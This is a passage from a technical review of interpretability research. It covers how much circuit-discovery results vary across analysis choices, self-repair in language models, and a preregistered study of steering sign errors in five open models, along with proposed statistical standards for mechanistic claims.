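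Mahale's analyses produced nine different claims, with a flip rate of 73.2% out of a possible maximum of about 89%. The most common claim, reached in 41.1% of analyses, was that the circuit is distributed and lies mainly in early layers. The next most common, at 28.5%, was that it is sparse and lies mainly in late layers. If the claim leaves out size, the flip rate is 57.3%, and in about 42% of all pairs the two analyses place the circuit at opposite ends of the model.

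The circuits themselves also overlapped little. Of all the edges that appear in either of two circuits, the median pair shared 4%.

### How much circuit size explains

The circuits range from 10 edges to 10,000. A third have 10 edges and 27% have 10,000. Even if a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one, the two share only 0.1% of their combined edges. Size differences alone prevent 47% of all pairs from sharing more than 4%. The median overlap of 4% is therefore mostly a result of these differences.

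Size also explains much of the contradiction between the claims about early and late layers. All 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 edges received the same claim, which the counts imply was the one about early layers. The claim about sparse circuits in late layers must come mostly from circuits of 10 or 20 edges. Someone looking for a place to intervene would have little reason to see these claims as competing, because a circuit with 10,000 edges includes almost a third of the model and barely narrows down where to intervene.

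Mahale checked whether agreeing on one choice would solve the problem. The table gives the flip rate among analyses that share the same option:

| Choice that all analysts share | Options | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.2% |
| Measure of the circuit's performance | 4 | 59.4% |
| Replacement for the excluded activations | 7 | 70.1% |
| Method for scoring edges | 7 (6 ran) | 70.2% |
| Performance threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
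| Way of corrupting the prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompt | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

No single choice helps much, but a technical standard could fix several at once, and these figures do not show what that would achieve.

The strictest control leaves size out of the claim and compares only circuits of the same size. The flip rate falls to 27.1% (95% confidence interval 25.5% to 28.6%), still above the 20% limit that Mahale set in advance. This average mostly combines pairs of ten-edge circuits, which disagree 45% of the time, with pairs of 10,000-edge circuits, which never disagree. Together they make up 89% of the same-size comparisons. At sizes from 10 to 2,000 edges, where a circuit could help someone choose a location, the rates range from 34% to 58%.

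### Why the comparison with random circuits reverses

Mahale also drew random circuits of the same sizes. Over all pairs, the discovered circuits disagreed more often than the random ones, at 73.2% against 67.7%. Among pairs of the same size, they disagreed less often, at 27.5% against 42.3% with the size class still in the claim. An invented example with four circuits of each kind shows how both can be true:

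| | Two small circuits | Two large circuits | Disagreement, all pairs | Disagreement, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered | Late, late | Early, early | 4 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| Random | Late, early | Early, early | 3 of 6 | 1 of 2 |

The discovered circuits match perfectly within each size, but the small and large ones indicate different layers. The random circuits are less consistent within each size, but they differ less overall because one of the small ones happens to match the large ones.

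In Mahale's data, four fifths of pairs compare circuits of different sizes, so these pairs largely determine the overall disagreement rate. The published figures imply that the discovered circuits disagree in about 85% of these pairs and the random circuits in about 74%. The random circuits' rate is artificially low because those with 1,000 edges or more touch every component in the model, so they all receive the same claim.

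The same-size comparison is fairer, and it suggests that discovered circuits carry some information. But they have an advantage only up to 200 edges. From 500 to 2,000 edges, the random circuits agree more, again because they touch nearly everything.

### What limits the 73.2%

The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared.

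The flip rate also depends on the wording of the program's claims. With other boundaries between the size classes, the rate ranges from 70% to 77%. A claim with only two possible values, meant for a person affected by an automated decision, flips in 39.5% of pairs.

The 52.3% of analyses that yielded no circuit are a more serious problem because they were unevenly spread across metrics. Analyses failed to yield a circuit 0.3% of the time when they used comprehensiveness (how much performance the model loses without the circuit) and 77.9% of the time when they used sufficiency (how well the circuit performs alone). Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the remaining analyses instead of the planned 25%, and many of the circuits may contribute to the model's performance without being able to do the task alone.

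A multiverse analysis gives every combination of settings equal weight, whereas analysts tend to use the defaults and copy one another. The 73.2% describes the range of available choices, so two analysts might disagree less often in practice.

### Different circuits, same computation

A flip rate matters less if the different circuits do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that they did in five Pythia models on a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then other words, then A B C, and should continue with D. They extracted 75 circuits in all, using rare words, common words and words of intermediate frequency. In the largest model, circuits from different frequency ranges shared only 37% of their edges, but repeated extractions from the same range shared only 39%.

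They then tested the edges that appeared for only one range. When they added these to the edges common to all conditions, accuracy on the other conditions rose 81% to 97% as much as it did on the condition where the added edges were found. Edges that seemed specific to rare words, for example, helped almost as much with common words. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

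To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to answer either by copying from the prompt or by recalling a memorised table. They disabled components in six of these models and confirmed that copying depended on attention and recall depended on MLPs. Circuits for the two routes shared 21% of their edges, while repeated extractions of the same route shared 79%, and edges specific to one route did not help the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in models built to have them.

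Mahale's answer is that the circuits in the multiverse do not behave alike. Two circuits agreed on whether they got a prompt right 60.3% of the time, which is close to what chance would produce. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two circuits are each right on 95% of prompts and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 90.5% of prompts (0.95² + 0.05²). Kappa is then 0, despite the high agreement. Mahale's kappa was 0.015, and it stayed below 0.05 at every size.

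This is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it seems. The smallest circuits chose the right name 51% of the time, and guessing would give 50%, so they do not do the task and cannot be alternative mechanisms for it. The most accurate circuits were right about 95% of the time, so their low kappa shows only that their few errors fell on different prompts. Mahale also does not explain how the test matches prompts across seeds, since each seed selects different prompts.

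The agreement figures do not establish a shared mechanism either. In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, but unrelated errors would produce about 79% to 92% agreement given the circuits' average accuracies. Bayat Makou and colleagues' stronger evidence for a shared mechanism is that edges found in one condition work in the others. Mahale did not test this, and Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the words but not the settings, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

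### Accurate circuits that barely overlap

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used the same model and task as Mahale but avoided the problem of inaccurate circuits. They searched for circuits that work with every other edge set to zero, and penalised overlap with circuits already found. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both chose the right name every time but shared only 4.1% of their combined edges. They are similar in size, so size cannot explain the low overlap. Over 20 runs, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy and had only 11 edges in common.

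Removing either circuit reduced accuracy to about 46%, even though at least 92% of the other circuit's edges remained. If this were simple overdetermination, the other circuit should have kept the task intact. The search is designed to favour circuits whose removal does this damage, but the result still shows that a circuit that works alone may fail when other parts of the model are also active.

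One of their smallest circuits suggests that a circuit can also work differently from the full model. Its three edges run from the input to the first MLP, then to head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output, and it chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. Yet that head is one of two that Wang and colleagues had found pushing against the right name. The small circuit gives the head no information about where to attend, so the head may suppress every name in the prompt. Because "John" appears twice, it would be suppressed twice, leaving "Mary" ahead. If so, the circuit shows what the head can do in isolation but not how the full model normally finds the answer.

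### Variation from prompts and estimation

Circuits can change even when the settings stay the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) traced part of this variation to the edge scores. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often about half the mean. For estimates from edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averages of such scores are noisy, and a small change in an average can move a borderline edge into or out of the circuit.

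Méloux and colleagues repeated circuit discovery on 100 bootstrap samples, each drawn with replacement from the original prompts. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of circuits shared 56% of their combined edges on average. The average was 79% with newly generated datasets and 80% with paraphrased prompts. Bootstrap overlap may be lower partly because each sample omits about 37% of the original examples. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its bootstrap overlap averages above 80%.

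Changing the settings had larger effects. In one Llama model, some circuits shared only 7% to 9% of their edges with the median circuit. For indirect object identification, though, every circuit from that model had at most 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so the low overlap is partly due to differences among circuits that failed to explain the model's behavior.

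Some of this instability is estimation error, which better methods can reduce. Earlier versions of the method give equal weight to gradients measured at several points between the corrupted and the normal prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) instead weights each gradient by how much the edge's activation changes in that step. With this change, circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as before, and often more.

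Other variation reflects real differences between prompts. Wu and colleagues also found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small. The sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common. Averaging over both groups could hide this difference. They argue that steering through a circuit found on some templates may therefore have unpredictable effects on others.

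### Testing a single circuit

Before these studies, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had turned the idea of a good circuit into statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other about half the time.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to that of the full model.
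- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge added at random. This test uses a Bonferroni correction.

The circuit for indirect object identification failed all three tests, and about 20% of its edges could be removed with little effect. Two circuits written into models by hand passed every test, so the standard is attainable.

Shi and colleagues also found that the indirect object circuit matched the full model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. A circuit can thus outperform large random circuits without being complete or minimal. These tests evaluate one given circuit, so they cannot show whether another analyst would have found a different circuit that performs equally well.

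### Choosing where to intervene

Analysts who disagree about the circuit could still choose interventions that work equally well, just as researchers could edit facts at almost any layer. Mahale did not intervene on the circuits, so the flip rate does not measure how often an intervention would fail. But it does show that one analysis is a poor basis for ruling out the rest of the model.

One response is to run the analysis several times and keep what recurs. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting the circuit at least three times and keeping the edges that most extractions select, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. *Certified Circuits* takes a related approach in image models. Its method leaves borderline components undecided and finds similar circuits across random seeds.

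*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) tested whether the recurring parts of a circuit are also better places to intervene. The method prunes the same graph under several settings and keeps the edges that survive all of them. On 20 prompts, Parekh copied activations from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4 when activations were copied at the surviving circuit's nodes, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 1.6 for nodes matched on estimated influence. The matched nodes should not do worse than random ones, so the matching may have been poor, but the surviving circuit also clearly beat the random nodes.

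Stability was much less useful for ranking individual edges. The rank correlation between how often an edge survived and the effect of removing it was only 0.29. Stability can therefore narrow the search, but someone choosing among the surviving edges still has to test them.

When two analyses identify different layers, the useful next step is to intervene at both, and at an equal number of random components of the same type, on prompts built from new templates. If both locations work better than the random components, the disagreement matters little for that intervention. If neither does, the circuits have not helped to choose where to intervene, even if they reproduce the model's answers well.

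## A preregistered test of whether locating sign errors helps to correct them

Mahale's analyses disagreed about which layers produce a behaviour, but Mahale did not try to change the behaviour at any of them. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) tried this with sign errors, a common mistake in mathematics, in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*. They looked for the layers where five open language models commit to a wrong plus or minus sign, then tried to reverse the sign there. They fixed most of their pass criteria before measuring anything on the test cases. In every model, most of the errors they could analyse arose late in the network, yet the same intervention reversed 93% of errors in one set of cases and only 4% in another.

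This refutes the idea that a decision is easy to change once someone has located it. It is much weaker evidence about whether better localisation makes success more likely, because their measure of localisation was high everywhere.

### One wrong sign

The models solved two kinds of problem. In one, they calculated the determinant of a 4×4 matrix, which is a single number, by combining four smaller determinants with alternating signs. In the other, they used integration by parts, which replaces one integral with a product minus another integral: ∫u dv = uv − ∫v du. In both, a model can do the rest of the arithmetic correctly and still get a sign wrong.

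Qwen2.5-72B, for example, had to find a determinant whose true value is 83. The four terms should have been 345, −160, −120 and 18. The model wrote a minus instead of a plus before the third term, which turned −120 into 120, and then added the terms correctly to get 323.

The other models were Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B and Phi-4 (14B). Agarwal and colleagues compared every answer with an exact solution. When an answer was wrong, one language model looked for the first wrong value, a second checked the result, and a person reviewed ambiguous cases. A case counted as a sign error only if the first wrong value had the right size and the wrong sign. Of the 1,528 errors they collected, 1,037 involved a written minus and 491 a written plus.

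The test uses five models and two tasks, which makes ten model-task cells, each with its own discovery and held-out batch. The discovery batches contain 1,000 cases, about half errors and half correct answers. The held-out batches contain 2,253 cases from new problems, 1,024 of them errors.

### Choosing the layers and reversing the sign

To locate a decision, Agarwal and colleagues replayed the model's own solution up to the token before the sign. They applied the logit lens at every layer and calculated the written sign's lead, which is its logit (the score before the softmax) minus the other sign's. Each additional logit of lead multiplies the odds of the written sign over the other by about 2.7. They dropped cases with a lead below 2 at the final layer. In the rest, they located the decision at the layer with the largest lead, and called the decision late if that layer was in the last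 quarter of the network.

They then split the final lead into the contributions of individual layers and chose two or three late MLP layers in each model that push towards the written sign. They call these habit layers. The intervention acts on two of them at once, along a direction built from the rows of the unembedding matrix for the two signs:

d = W_U("−") − W_U("+")

h′ = h − α(h · d̂)d̂

Here h is the layer's output, α is the dose, and d̂ is d adjusted for the model's final rescaling and scaled to length 1. If a layer's output has a component of 4 along this direction, doses of 1, 2 and 3 change that component to 0, −4 and −8. A flip means that the other sign now scores higher.

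At the highest dose, this flipped 294 of the 923 errors with a written minus across both batches. A random direction of the same size flipped one. This control rules out general disturbance as the cause, but it is easy to pass because a random direction barely overlaps with the difference between the two output rows, so it can hardly favour one sign over the other. The control also does not test whether the habit layers are better places to push than other late layers.

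Agarwal and colleagues tested the choice of layers more directly by removing the contributions of up to five chosen layers together and comparing the result with 40 random sets of five layers. On held-out determinant errors, removing the chosen layers produced 41 flips in Llama, compared with an average of 11.5 for the random sets. The figures were 24 and 2.1 in Qwen, 22 and 5.5 in Gemma, 11 and 4.0 in Mistral, and 2 and 3.4 in Phi-4. Localisation therefore found layers that matter in four of the five models. But the random sets seem to come from anywhere in the network, so part of the advantage may come from depth alone, and random late layers would be a fairer comparison.

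### The results in ten cells

The table gives held-out flips at a dose of 3 for errors with a written minus. The late shares also include discovery cases and errors with a written plus.

| Model | Task | Late share | Flips | Mean change in lead, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Determinant | 72% | 17 of 41 (41%) | −5.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Determinant | 94% | 42 of 121 (35%) | −4.5 |
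| Mistral-Small-24B | Determinant | 95% | 39 of 114 (34%) | −1.0 |
| Phi-4 | Determinant | 97% | 5 of 122 (4%) | −9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Determinant | 80% | 6 of 25 (24%) | −8.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Integration | 70% | 15 of 28 (54%) | −4.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Integration | 97% | 13 of 14 (93%) | −20.7 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Integration | 95% | 39 of 56 (70%) | −6.1 |
| Phi-4 | Integration | 100% | 3 of 68 (4%) | −15.1 |
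| Qwen2.5-72B | Integration | 100% | 10 of 25 (40%) | −7.2 |

Phi-4 has the highest late share on determinants and ties with Qwen for the highest on integration, but it has the lowest flip rate on both. Only 8 of its 190 errors flipped, compared with 181 of 424 in the other models, a difference too large to be explained by chance. The highest flip rate, 93%, is far less certain because it comes from 14 cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to nearly 100%, and the rate in the discovery batch was 8 of 12.

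In the last column, Phi-4's lead moved further than any other model's on determinants, and further than any but Llama's on integration. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses a common definition of steerability, the slope of the line relating steering strength to the average logit difference, and Braun also measures the effect of steering as a change in logit difference. By such measures, Phi-4 would be among the most steerable of the five models. It is unsteerable only when steering is measured by flips, although flips are the better measure for anyone who wants to change the sign.

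A flip changes one sign in a replayed solution, which is not the same as correcting the answer. When Agarwal and colleagues let the models continue writing at high doses, the solutions often ended without a readable answer. In 21 of the 294 flips, the edit reversed a sign that had been right.

The replay may also be faulty for two models, Gemma and Mistral. All the models wrote at temperature 0, always choosing the most likely token, so the written sign should nearly always lead on replay. It led in only 66 of the 126 determinant errors in Gemma's held-out steering test, and in 80 of Mistral's 132. In the rest, Agarwal and colleagues may have measured the wrong token. Such cases can't flip, so the rates for these two models are probably too low. If we count only cases where the written sign led, whether plus or minus, Mistral's determinant rate is 58% and Phi-4's is still 4%.

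### Removing minus signs rather than mistakes

Agarwal and colleagues applied the same edit to correct answers. These are the determinant results at a dose of 3, with both batches combined:

| Model | Wrong minus flips | Wrong plus flips | Correct minus flips | Correct plus flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 33 of 84 | 2 of 131 | 74 of 126 | 6 of 62 |
| Llama | 42 of 121 | 29 of 68 | 131 of 138 | 0 of 72 |
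| Mistral | 62 of 185 | 21 of 38 | 92 of 147 | 42 of 53 |
| Phi-4 | 6 of 173 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 176 | 1 of 23 |
| Qwen | 11 of 39 | 0 of 104 | 66 of 159 | 0 of 29 |

Across both tasks, the edit flipped 44% of correct minus signs (539 of 1,239) and 32% of wrong ones. This is unsurprising, because the direction represents only the difference between two output tokens, not whether a minus sign is correct. Anyone using the edit to correct errors would first have to know which signs are wrong, and could then change them directly in the text.

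The models differ partly because their habit layers do different things. Agarwal and colleagues call a layer a stamp if it pushes towards minus whichever sign the model writes, and an amplifier if it pushes further towards the sign the model is about to write. Qwen's layers are stamps, so reversing them doesn't change plus signs, whereas reversing Llama's amplifiers also flips many wrong plus signs.

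All of Llama's correct plus signs survived the edit, which Agarwal and colleagues take as evidence that it is specific to minus. But Llama's layer 79 pushes these answers towards plus by 3.4 logits on average, so reversing its output must have pushed them towards minus. They may have survived only because Llama's correct answers have such a large final lead, with a median of 26 logits.

Copying activations from correct answers into errors was no more successful. In Llama, replacing layer 79's output with its average over correct answers flipped 27 of 189 errors, but that average included both plus and minus answers. When the correct answers were limited to those with the same written sign as the error, only 8 errors flipped, and the wrong sign's lead over the right one grew on average.

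### Why Phi-4 resists

Phi-4's wrong signs have very large margins. In the discovery batch, the median margin on determinants was 17.8 logits, or odds of about 54 million to one in favour of the wrong sign. The medians for the other models' determinant errors were below 8. At a dose of 3, the edit reduced Phi-4's margin to about 58% of its original value, and a proportional reduction never brings a margin to zero. The only two discovery errors that flipped had the smallest margins, 3.5 and 3.75.

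The decision is also spread over many layers. Fifteen MLP layers contribute to the wrong sign on determinants, and the two that Agarwal and colleagues steered supply only 19% of the MLPs' total push towards it. On held-out errors, these two layers contributed 1.67 and 1.16 logits. Reversing them at a dose of 3 should lower the wrong sign's lead by 3 × (1.67 + 1.16), or about 8.5, if nothing else changes. The measured drop was 8.0, so most of the steering's effect reached the output, but it was too small to overcome the average lead of 19.5.

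Stronger doses work on some cases. At a dose of 12, steering one layer flipped 29 of 40 discovery errors in integration. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated a dose for each case from its earlier responses, up to a limit of 15. Steering both layers this way flipped 5 of 10 determinant errors and 2 of 6 integration errors.

They conclude that margin and redundancy can be measured only by intervening. That is wrong for the margin, which is the difference between two of the model's output logits and can be computed from any ordinary run. Before steering, a researcher could multiply the chosen layers' contributions by the dose and compare the product with the margin. For Phi-4's determinant errors, the product is 8.5 and the margin is 19.5, so the researcher would correctly predict that most of the errors will not flip. Agarwal and colleagues did not test the more useful question of whether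 the layer contributions improve predictions that already use the margin.

Another predictor uses more compute: it steers the model for a few tokens and gives the resulting activations to a classifier. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports that this predictor reached a macro-F1 of around 0.8 on new pairs of prompts and concepts.

### Redundancy and self-repair

Besides overdetermination, an intervention can fail because of the hydra effect, also called self-repair, in which other components compensate for a disabled one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model. When they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs that normally suppress the most likely token also suppressed it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70%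 of the lost logits.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models from several families self-repair when a single attention head is removed, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Perhaps 30% of the self-repair came from normalisation, which rescales activations before the output. Removing a head tends to shrink the activations, so the model divides them by a smaller number and the remaining contributions have more effect on the output.

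Self-repair can make localisation misleading because both the main components and their backups can look unimportant. When GPT-2 Small has to choose the right name, disabling the three main heads lowers that name's lead of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. The backups look unimportant while the main heads are working. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model. Their method measures how much each head's importance grows after the main heads are disabled. It separated the known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that uses only the intact model.

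Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that components switch on in response to damage. They weakened the main signal gradually in a true-or-false task, and found that the contributions of 68 out of 81 later neurons and directions changed along roughly straight lines:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the main signal, from 1 in the normal model to −1 when it is reversed, and γ is fixed. For 52 of the 68 components, γ is negative, so they oppose the main signal even in the normal model, and disabling the signal only releases that opposition. The size of γ also correlated with how closely a component's weights align with the main signal (ρ of 0.55 to 0.82 in four models), so some resistance may be predictable without intervening. But the alignment doesn't show whether a component opposes or supports the signal.

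Not every circuit has a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched four models for a second circuit after removing the first and found no compact one that worked.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute much of their result to self-repair, because removing one layer usually did little while removing several did much more. But the same pattern would appear if the layers' effects simply added up. If five layers each contribute one logit, removing one loses one logit and removing all five loses five. Self-repair would make the joint loss larger than the sum of the separate losses. This happened in GPT-2 Small, where disabling the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of disabling each separately.

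Only for Qwen's held-out determinant errors does the joint effect clearly exceed what the single-layer effects could add up to. The two strongest single-layer effects there were 0.46 and 0.42 logits, so five layers could add up to at most 2.14 logits, while the joint effect was 2.52. In the other nine cells, the single-layer effects are large enough to account for the joint effect.

When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the outputs of all fifteen contributing layers in Phi-4 with their averages, the lead fell by only 1.34 logits. The averages may have left most of the layers' push towards minus in place, which would look like very strong self-repair. A layer that pushes towards minus on nearly every case also does so on average, and the written sign is a minus in 86% of Phi-4's determinant errors.

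### What the researchers fixed in advance

Agarwal and colleagues wrote a plan for each model and a second one for Llama's integration errors. Before the held-out run, they saved each plan in their code repository together with the held-out cases and the chosen layers. They saved the Llama and Qwen plans between 31 August and 1 September 2026, Gemma's on 13 September, Mistral's on 14 September and Phi-4's on 15 September.

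Each plan makes six predictions with its own pass criteria, and these are the verdicts:

| Prediction | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The decision comes late | Pass | Pass | Near-miss | Near-miss | Pass |
| Habit layers push towards the written sign | Pass | Pass | Near-miss | Pass | Pass |
| The direction separates minus from plus | Pass | Miss | Near-miss | Pass | Pass (different test) |
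| Removing the direction or the layers lowers the lead | Pass | Pass | Near-miss | Pass | Pass (predicted little effect) |
| The signal also affects correct answers as expected | Pass | Pass | Not scored | Pass | Pass (predicted few flips, on errors) |
| Steering flips errors | Pass (exploratory) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass (predicted few flips) |

That makes 23 passes out of 29. Gemma has no verdict on correct answers because Agarwal and colleagues withdrew that criterion on the day they saved the plan, before measuring anything. The six failures were:

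| Model | What the plan required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | At least 50% of decisions at layer 55 or later in each task | 42.9% and 39.7% |
| Gemma | Layers 55 and 58 both push towards the written sign | +0.91 and −0.35 logits |
| Gemma | A particular order of minus and plus cases along the direction | Reverse order at layers 58 and 60 |
| Gemma | Removing the layers lowers the lead by at least 1.5, and beats random sets in at least 30% of cases | 1.24 and 26.2% |
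| Mistral | Late decisions in at least 40% of determinant and 60% of integration errors | 52.1% and 55.7% |
| Qwen | A particular order of minus and plus cases at layers 75 and 78 | Reverse order, as predicted only at layer 79 |

Reporting these failures makes the study far easier to assess than one with no fixed plan. It also corrects the headline result on localisation. Under the plans, which include all held-out errors without requiring a final lead of 2, the late shares range from 40% to 95% instead of 70% to 100%. Part of that drop comes from the stricter definition of late used for Gemma, which includes only the last tenth of the network.

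The total of 23 includes Llama's steering test, which was not in its original plan. Without it, the count is 22 of 28. Phi-4's plan combined the two tasks, so it passed the first prediction even though its integration result of 92.2% was below the required 95%. Mistral missed the threshold only on integration and failed the same prediction. The criteria also vary in difficulty. Gemma's steering had to flip only 5% of errors, while Mistral's had to flip 20% on determinants and 40% on integration. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they used what they learned from earlier models to set later criteria.

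The paper is also inconsistent about which Gemma layers were planned. The scorecard lists layers 55 and 58, with a note that the held-out data later pointed to 58 and 60. The steering results come from 58 and 60, which another appendix describes as the planned pair. If the held-out data influenced that choice, Gemma's flip rates are not a clean test. The Phi-4 result is unaffected.

The record is in the researchers' own Git repository rather than an independent registry. Git lets users set the date of a commit and rewrite earlier history, so the dates cannot prove that the plans came first. Nothing in the paper suggests that they didn't, but a registry with its own timestamps would show the order.

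### Where the prediction about Phi-4 came from

Agarwal and colleagues emphasise that they predicted the best-localised model would steer least. The evidence suggests that they foresaw Phi-4's resistance from interventions on the discovery batch rather than from its localisation results.

Steering had flipped only 1 of 51 determinant errors and 1 of 40 integration errors in that batch. Removing the chosen layers together had increased the wrong sign's lead by 0.43 and 1.61 logits respectively. The plan for Phi-4 predicts that removal will have no effect or "backfire", which matches these results and would be an odd prediction to make from localisation alone. The paper does not date the discovery-phase experiments, but it concludes that a localisation map does not reveal the properties that made Phi-4 resist correction.

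The held-out result therefore shows that Phi-4's resistance extends to new problems of the same kind. This is useful to know because a small discovery sample could have been misleading. But the researchers could make the prediction only because they had already tried the intervention on a few dozen cases.

### What the ten cells can show about the correlation

Across the ten cells, the correlation between late share and flip rate is −0.10. Even if the cells were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.69 to 0.57. Without Phi-4's two cells, the correlation is +0.25.

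These figures are so uninformative partly because every late share lies between 70% and 100%. Statisticians call this restriction of range. If two measures have a correlation of r in a broad population, and a sample has only a fraction u of the population's standard deviation on the first measure, the expected correlation in the sample is:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose late share and flip rate have a correlation of 0.6 across a wide range of decisions, and late share has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. In the ten cells its standard deviation is about 12 points, so the ratio u is 0.4 and the expected correlation falls to 0.29. Ten cells are too few to distinguish that from zero. Estimating the relation would require decisions that models make early or gradually, as well as late ones.

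Late share may also be a poor measure of localisation. Agarwal and colleagues gave the models 48 plain subtraction problems, such as 476 − 675, and the models wrote the right sign in 237 of 240 answers. In four of the five models, the choice of sign came late every time, most often at the final layer, while in Gemma it came late in 22 of 48 answers. So a late peak seems normal when these models write a sign, and depth can produce it without any special mechanism for errors.

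A measure of how few layers make the decision would be more relevant to intervention. By that measure, Phi-4 might be one of the worst-localised models, since fifteen layers contribute to the decision and removing the chosen layers did no better than removing random ones. Its resistance to intervention would then fit the idea that localisation predicts steerability. Agarwal and colleagues have refuted the claim that lateness is enough, which is narrower than the claim in their title.

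Hase and colleagues had already found a similar gap for facts. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), researchers could read a concept from Gemma's activations but could not use it to steer the model's behaviour. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the opposite. Steering made a Llama model name the right capital city 88% of the time, although the right answer was among the logit lens's top ten tokens only 5.6% of the time. Billa did find that the logit lens predicts steering success, but mainly when both measure the same output token.

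### Stamps and amplifiers as a predictor

Agarwal and colleagues' results do not fit their suggestion that the type of mechanism predicts steerability better than its location, and that subtraction works better on stamps than on amplifiers. Llama has the clearest amplifiers but also the highest flip rate, 93% on integration errors. On determinant errors, Llama's flip rate is 35%, compared with 24% for Qwen, which has the clearest stamp. Gemma's layer 58 acts as a stamp on determinant errors and an amplifier on integration errors, yet more of the integration errors flip.

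Only Phi-4 supports the amplifier half of the proposal, and its layers are a mix of both types. Because only one of the five models is a clear exception, anything unusual about Phi-4 would predict the result equally well. For instance, it has the largest margins and is the smallest of the five models.

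## The Predict-Intervene-Validate procedure and other proposed standards

The researchers in the sign-error study chose their own pass criteria, which varied considerably between models. Several papers from 2026 propose common rules for such tests. *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, 2026) demonstrates the most detailed proposal, Predict-Intervene-Validate (PIV), on hundreds of small networks. Researchers can't train hundreds of copies of a large language model, so to use PIV on one they have to decide what else can count as a repetition.

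### Three stages and a demonstration

Bugaud tested a claim about Elman networks, an old and simple kind of recurrent network. Such a network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers after each symbol. The proposed mechanism consists of entries in that list whose values hardly depend on which symbol comes next. The test has three stages:

1. **Predict.** The researcher derives a prediction that could turn out wrong, records the exact test, and only then generates the test data. On 300 new networks, Bugaud's blind predictions had an AUROC of 0.97. At the cut-off fixed in advance, 97.8% of the positive predictions were right, and they caught 92.0% of the true positives.
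2. **Intervene.** The researcher changes the mechanism by editing weights or holding activations at fixed values. This stage requires controls, several strengths of intervention, effect sizes and a report of possible confounds. All 393 of Bugaud's operations on the proposed mechanism produced a break.
3. **Validate.** The researcher tests whether the claim still holds under new conditions, without retuning any settings. It held in 160 out of 160 cases at 12.5 times the original scale.

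Bugaud also reports that 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed thresholds fixed in advance. Readers need to know how many hypotheses were tested in order to correct for multiple comparisons.

The p-values for the perfect scores, below 10⁻⁴² and 10⁻⁷¹, are poor measures of effect size. A confidence bound is easier to use. If the cases are independent, 393 successes out of 393 imply a true rate of at least 99.2% with 95% confidence, and 160 out of 160 imply at least 98.1%. If some cases were operations on the same network, they would not be independent, and the bounds would be looser.

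PIV requires researchers to consider confounds at the second stage. To support a claim of usefulness, they should also compare the first stage's predictions with a simple baseline. If a network's training loss predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.95, for example, the mechanism's 0.97 would be only a small improvement. Researchers should likewise enter layer depth before an explanation score in a regression.

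The setting is also narrow. In *Which Regular Languages Admit Provably Correct RNN Implementations?*, Bugaud studies guarantees that an Elman network will keep giving right answers on longer sequences. The guarantees cover only tasks where a "yes" can never turn back into a "no", such as checking whether a sequence has contained a certain pattern. They exclude tasks such as checking whether a symbol has appeared an even number of times. *Combining Theory and Benchmarks for Length Generalisation* reports that a similar guarantee could be established for only 1 of 20 GRUs and none of 20 LSTMs, two more elaborate kinds of recurrent network. The three stages may suit language models, but it is not reasonable to expect success rates near 100% there.

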